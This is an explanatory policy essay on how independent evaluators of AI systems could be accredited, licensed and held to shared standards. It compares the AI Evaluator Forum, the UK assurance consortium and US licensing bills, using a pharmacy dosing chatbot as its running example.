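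The laboratory that runs the dose test would need a different accreditation, to ISO/IEC 17025, a 2017 standard for testing laboratories of every kind. But in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues point out that an evaluator can apply a method correctly even when the method doesn't support the conclusion. Even an accredited laboratory, for example, could run the dose test perfectly with questions that no customer would ask.

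In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) found that few existing resources examine both how people develop an AI system and what happens when people use it. Their team at Carnegie Mellon University built a prototype that covers both. A buyer such as a pharmacy manager needs both, because a good test result today is weak evidence of what the maker will do when a customer reports a mistake next month.

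A charity that has written a good dose test can offer its method to the standards committee, license its questions to accredited laboratories, or seek accreditation and do the testing itself. It could also run a proficiency test, in which an organiser sends the same sample to several laboratories and compares their answers. For example, the charity could send ten laboratories a chatbot that never warns customers about paracetamol in cold remedies, and count how many notice. ISO/IEC 17043 sets requirements for organisers of such tests. Kalkar and colleagues suggest hiding the samples among evaluators' routine work where possible, since people may be more careful when they know someone is checking.

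Licensing the questions probably suits most small groups best. Suppose accreditation costs £30,000 a year in fees and paperwork (an invented figure). A charity that tests five chatbots a year would have to add £6,000 to the price of each test, while a firm that tests 100 would add £300. The charity could license its questions to the firm and earn money from its expertise in medicines without paying for its own accreditation.

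### Three ways to agree on rules

Evaluators, the British government and American legislators are trying to create common rules for assessors. The table compares their approaches. The entries for American licensing partly describe proposals, because the laws differ and most are new.

| | AI Evaluator Forum | UK AI Assurance Stakeholder Consortium | American licensing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Evaluators | Eight core members, with advice from industry | Legislators choose the risks, and usually an agency chooses the assessors |
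| Who pays | Evaluators, mostly in staff time | No announced fee, but members give staff time | Companies, through compulsory fees, in the design by Kalkar and colleagues |
| How compliance is checked | Readers can compare an evaluator's report with the rules | Probably through a professional register | An agency can review assessors' work and withdraw licences |
| How rules change | The Forum issues new versions | Undecided after the first year | New laws or new agency rules |

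### Rules from the evaluators

A group of evaluators founded the AI Evaluator Forum in December 2025. Its first document, AEF-1, sets minimum conditions for access, payment and conflicts of interest. Conrad Stosz of Transluce, a non-profit research laboratory, is its first-named author. Other authors work at METR and AVERI, Miles Brundage's non-profit.

The evaluators had practical reasons to write AEF-1. Kalkar and colleagues cite it for reports that developers have restricted evaluators' access to their models and demanded results in very little time. An evaluator that objects alone may lose the job to a competitor, but if every competent evaluator insists on the same minimum conditions, the developer has nobody else to hire. The Forum's rules are therefore likely to be most effective in subjects with very few evaluators, such as biological weapons, and least effective for ordinary chatbots,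 which hundreds of firms offer to assess. Members must limit their shared conditions to quality and independence, because an agreement on prices could break competition law.

AEF-1 requires people to step aside from an evaluation if they or a close family member directly own shares in the company being evaluated. But the rule would not exclude a tester who hoped to get a job there, or whose closest friends already had one. This gap matters because the pool of qualified evaluators is small and overlaps heavily with developers' staff, as the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Going pro* (2025) found. Evaluators who write their own rules may overlook conflicts that everyone they know considers normal.

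The Forum has no legal power over evaluators or developers, but evaluators can make their conduct easier to check. METR, for example, publishes a conflict-of-interest policy and promises to disclose in its reports any conflict it can't remove. Readers can then judge those conflicts for themselves, though few pharmacy managers will have time to do so.

The main advantage of this approach is speed. In 2026 the Forum added separate conditions for evaluators who work inside a developer with access like an employee's, and it did not have to wait for a parliament or an international committee to agree.

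### The British consortium

DSIT convened the AI Assurance Stakeholder Consortium in June 2026 to help turn AI assurance into a recognised profession. BCS, the Chartered Institute for IT, leads it. BCS's *Government launches new consortium to build trust in AI* lists the other core members as UKAS, the standards body BSI, the National Physical Laboratory, the Ada Lovelace Institute, the Chartered Quality Institute and two independent experts. BCS does not describe any voting rules.

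This membership is well suited to setting up a certification system, since BSI helps write standards, UKAS accredits assessors, and NPL has expertise in measurement. It is less well suited to representing people who build tests, because none of the core members is a small non-profit that mainly does this work. AISI isn't a core member either, although it shares the government's measurement work with NPL. There are also observers and an industry advisory group led by techUK, the technology industry's trade association.

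The consortium has five tasks for its first year, according to BCS's *AI assurance leading a new profession responsibly*:

- a framework of the skills that assurance professionals need
- a voluntary code of ethics and a process for registering people who follow it
- requirements for the information that assessors should receive
- recommendations on data standards and on compatibility with other countries' rules
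- recommendations on how to develop the profession

The work on information could help small evaluators most. If the consortium told companies in its guidelines to give assessors the exact product version and any complaints about it, a charity testing a chatbot could cite the guidelines when the maker refused. But the guidelines will be voluntary, so a maker that had received 200 complaints about wrong doses could still withhold them.

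A professional register would let BCS or another body remove people who break the code. Removal is a penalty only if buyers check the register before hiring. The register also covers people rather than tools, so an honest, well-trained auditor could still use a bad test. techUK expects a professional certification scheme to follow, probably starting with AI auditing.

BCS favoured registration before it led the consortium. In its policy recommendations, BCS says the government should require AI practitioners to register professionally and ideally become chartered. As a membership body that supports careers in computing, it would probably gain members from such a rule. Registration may still be a good idea, but the government should allow other organisations to run registers too, with UKAS checking all of them against the same criteria.

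DSIT has convened the consortium for only one year at first, so it is also unclear who will keep the code and the skills framework up to date. A code written in early 2027 could easily omit a kind of AI system that becomes common in 2028.

The American government has a more open version of this approach. NIST invites organisations to join its AI Consortium by sending a letter of interest, so a small non-profit can apply without a minister having to select it. Six task groups work on different aspects of measurement and evaluation. Politicians still influence the agenda, and the consortium, formerly called the AI Safety Institute Consortium, now concentrates on innovation and adoption.

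### Licences for verification organisations

An independent verification organisation is a licensed group of experts that checks whether an AI system meets set criteria for safety and other qualities. Several American laws and bills would create such organisations or require similar audits. The best-known proposal is the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, which members of Congress Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released in June 2026 and which was still a discussion draft in October. Under the draft, CAISI would license the verification organisations, which would audit developers of the most advanced models twice a year for catastrophic risks.

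A separate bill, the FRONTIER AI Act, went further in July, when its sponsors introduced it in Congress. It would also require an assessment every six months, with licences from the Department of Commerce.

A California law from September 2026 lets organisations apply for official recognition as auditors but doesn't require any developer to hire one. Illinois will require large developers to have an independent audit every year from 2028, but its law doesn't name an authority to approve the auditors. The two laws could work well together if Illinois developers chose auditors that California had recognised.

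Connecticut is setting up a pilot with up to five verification organisations. A company that passes their checks can use the result to support its case in some lawsuits. This gives companies a reason to take part but also makes lenient verifiers more valuable to them, since a false pass could help a company defend itself against customers it harmed.

Most of these laws and bills wouldn't help the pharmacy chain, because they focus on catastrophes. Kalkar and colleagues argue that lawmakers should instead decide whether to require an outside check based on how a model is used. The same model might draft emails and screen job applicants, and only the screening may need a check. Several of the researchers work for organisations that promote or carry out evaluations and could gain from a wider market for them. Their argument is still sound, because a chatbot can recommend a fatal dose to a customer,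 and one death is far below the 50 in Anthropic's proposed definition of a catastrophe.

Under this design, a public or non-profit body would license each organisation for particular kinds of work. A licence to test AI classroom tutors, for example, would not cover tests of hacking ability. The body would regularly inspect a random sample of evaluations, the most important ones, and any that had attracted credible complaints. It would set a deadline for an organisation to correct minor faults. An organisation with serious or repeated faults would receive no new work while the body reviewed its licence.

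Assessors could also report that they had too little evidence to reach a conclusion, so the chatbot's maker would not pass by default if it refused to hand over its complaint records. A compulsory fund would pay for the assessments and assign the assessors, much like the clearinghouse the Federation of American Scientists proposed.

The draft Act departs from this design by giving licensing to CAISI, which already tests advanced models. Kalkar and colleagues think a licensing body should not carry out evaluations itself, because it would then have a conflict of interest. If a verification organisation found a serious danger that CAISI had missed, CAISI would have to judge the quality of work that made it look bad. Licensing would also be a large new task for a centre that received at most $10 million from Congress for 2026.

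The draft would protect verification organisations from lawsuits unless they commit wilful misconduct. This could help small non-profits, which might not be able to afford insurance against a claim for millions of dollars. But it would also prevent victims of a dangerous model from suing an organisation that carelessly passed it. Capping damages in proportion to an organisation's income would protect small groups without removing the incentive to be careful.

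Legal rules are also slow to change. As a compromise, Brundage and colleagues propose a non-profit "auditor of auditors", modelled on the American board that oversees the auditors of listed companies. The non-profit would write the standards, subject to final government approval, and could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. It could revise a test method in months, without a new law. An Ohio bill would instead let the state withdraw a licence when an organisation's methods become obsolete.

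### Is it too early for standards?

Jerry Sheehan of the OECD, an international organisation of mostly rich countries, argued that it was essential to develop AI standards now, while people are putting AI to use across the economy (*Jerry Sheehan's speech at AI Standards Hub Global Summit*). Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* describes sophisticated organisations that use AI and built their own checks largely from scratch because they had no shared standards. Fathom campaigns for verification organisations, so it has an interest in finding such a need, but this duplicated work is plausible.

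Timing is a stronger argument. Standards often take 18 to 36 months from proposal to publication, according to *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) from ITU, the United Nations agency for digital technology. At that pace, a committee that began in January 2027 would finish between July 2028 and January 2030. Illinois will require its first audits in 2028, so auditors there may have to start without a suitable standard. Waiting for the science to mature would leave them without one for longer.

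The same delay is a reason not to standardise too much. Kalkar and colleagues report that leading laboratories release a new model about every two months. At that rate, a laboratory would release 9 to 18 models while the committee worked, and a detailed method for testing the first might not suit the last. Evaluators also still disagree about basic questions. AISI reports that participants in the international network's discussions had not settled which measures to prioritise on a limited budget, or how much to publish about tests of dangerous abilities.

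NIST has responded with its *Outline Proposed Zero Draft Standard AI Testing, Evaluation, Verification and Validation*, which describes a general framework to help people design tests for their own systems. NIST doesn't plan to recommend specific methods, because they are changing too quickly. This avoids locking in a bad test, but two laboratories could both follow such a framework and still disagree about the dose chatbot.

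The choice is easier if some parts of a standard can be settled before others. Tiedrich (2026) begins *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap* by recommending a balance between standardisation and customisation. The OECD published the roadmap on its website, but the views are Tiedrich's own. For the dose test, evaluators everywhere could agree now to report the model version, the grader's instructions and the margin of error. Pharmacists in each country would still write their own questions, because medicine names and recommended doses differ.

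Shared definitions are also badly needed and may be ready for agreement. ITU's *AI Standards for Global Impact* notes that ISO, NIST, the OECD and several other bodies have each published their own vocabularies for risk and evidence. A buyer comparing two reports shouldn't have to find out which vocabulary each evaluator used. Choosing one definition of "unsafe answer" would take longer, since people disagree about whether refusing to help counts.

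Tiedrich's next step is to test AI throughout its life. A certificate for the pharmacy chatbot should therefore expire when the maker changes the model, unless a quick retest shows that the advice is still safe. If the maker changed the model every two months and each retest cost £10,000 (an invented price), it would pay £60,000 a year. A cheaper rule would require a full retest only when the chatbot's answers to a sample of 200 questions clearly changed. This could miss small changes, so the maker would also have to monitor real conversations.

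Analysis Group's *Affiliate Lee Tiedrich Charts a Path Toward Closing the AI Evaluation Gap* (2026) also suggests tailoring evaluations to the different organisations involved. For a pharmacy chatbot, the model's developer can test whether the model knows the maximum dose of paracetamol, but only the pharmacy can check whether staff respond when the chatbot refers a customer to them. A single standard for both would probably require evidence the developer doesn't have, or miss the most likely failure in the pharmacy.

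Evaluators can use guidance while committees work on formal standards. The July guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (2026) covers automated evaluations, partly because new evaluators will probably start with them. Members had discussed good practice for these tests in San Diego the previous December, and the guide followed about seven months later, less than half the minimum time a typical standard takes. If evaluators follow the guide and their scores agree more closely, a committee could turn it into a standard with some confidence.

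Governments seldom check whether a standard has any effect. In January, NIST (2026) published a proposal for measuring the impact of AI standards, with examples. For the dose test, a government could send 20 laboratories the same chatbot, after pharmacists had established that 3% of its answers were unsafe. Ten laboratories would follow the draft standard and ten would use their own methods. If the first group reported rates between 2% and 4% and the second between 1% and 8%, the standard would be worth adopting.

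### Small groups and large companies

Developing standards takes a lot of staff time. At the $195,000 salary that IFP assumes for CAISI's technical staff, a non-profit that sent one expert to a committee for a day a week would spend $39,000 a year, or between $58,500 and $117,000 if the standard took 18 months to three years to come out. A large developer can pay for several experts and send them to every meeting. It can also circulate a complete draft, which busy committee members may find easier to amend than to replace.

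The Frontier Model Forum, the large developers' industry body, has already tried to influence NIST's planned standard. *FMF Comments on NIST Outline of Draft TEVV Standard* (2025) asks for an appendix with separate guidance for advanced general-purpose AI, and offers the Forum's technical reports as a record of current practice. Separate guidance is reasonable, because testing whether a model can help someone make biological weapons has little in common with testing a system that sorts mail. But if NIST relied mainly on the Forum's reports, the standard could define good practice as what the developers already do.

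NIST may not be able to prevent this, because it plans to hand its draft to the international standards process and expects to have no more influence over the final text than a typical contributor. A government that wants a balanced standard should therefore pay for small non-profits, patients' groups and independent researchers to attend. Five grants of $39,000 would cost $195,000 a year, less than a tenth of the price of the dose test.

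Companies also pay for independent work on common rules. *Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (2026), by the British think tank RUSI with support from Google, proposed a shared set of access levels for outside evaluators. Shared levels would save evaluators from negotiating every contract from scratch. But a developer has an interest in how strict the security requirements are at each level. If evaluators needed a guarded building to see a model's internal workings, only large firms and governments could afford to do this work.

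Committees still need large companies' expertise, since these companies know how people build and use the most advanced models. Committees can use that expertise without giving the companies a majority. Kalkar and colleagues similarly suggest that the allocation committee of the fund that would pay assessors could take technical advice from companies but give them no vote.

### Standards that stop at the border

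Governments want standards that protect the public, but they also want to help their own industries. NIST (2026) says that CAISI will "advocate for U.S. interests", as well as for good measurement, in international discussions about AI evaluation. British ministers hope to make Britain the most trusted place in the world to develop AI. If each government designed its rules to suit its own companies, the chatbot's maker could need separate certificates for Britain, the US and the EU, and an evaluator could need three accreditations.

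American states could create the same problem within one country. The draft Great American AI Act would override some state AI laws, which would leave fewer rules but might remove stricter ones. Congress could instead set a national minimum and make a licence from one state valid in the others.

Mutual recognition would also work between countries. If UKAS and its American equivalents accepted each other's accreditations, a charity could qualify once and work in both markets. Britain could still require its own dose questions. The British consortium has a workstream on international compatibility, and BCS wants it to consider EU and American rules. It could start by checking which requirements already match.

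Poorer countries may have no accreditation body with AI expertise and little influence over the committees that write standards. Partnership on AI's *Closing the Assurance Divide* (2026) recommends that developing countries cooperate to share knowledge, pool resources and gain stronger representation. Five neighbouring countries could, for example, jointly pay for one laboratory and one seat on an international committee. If each contributed health workers who spoke the local languages, the laboratory could test whether a medicine chatbot was as safe in Swahili as in English.
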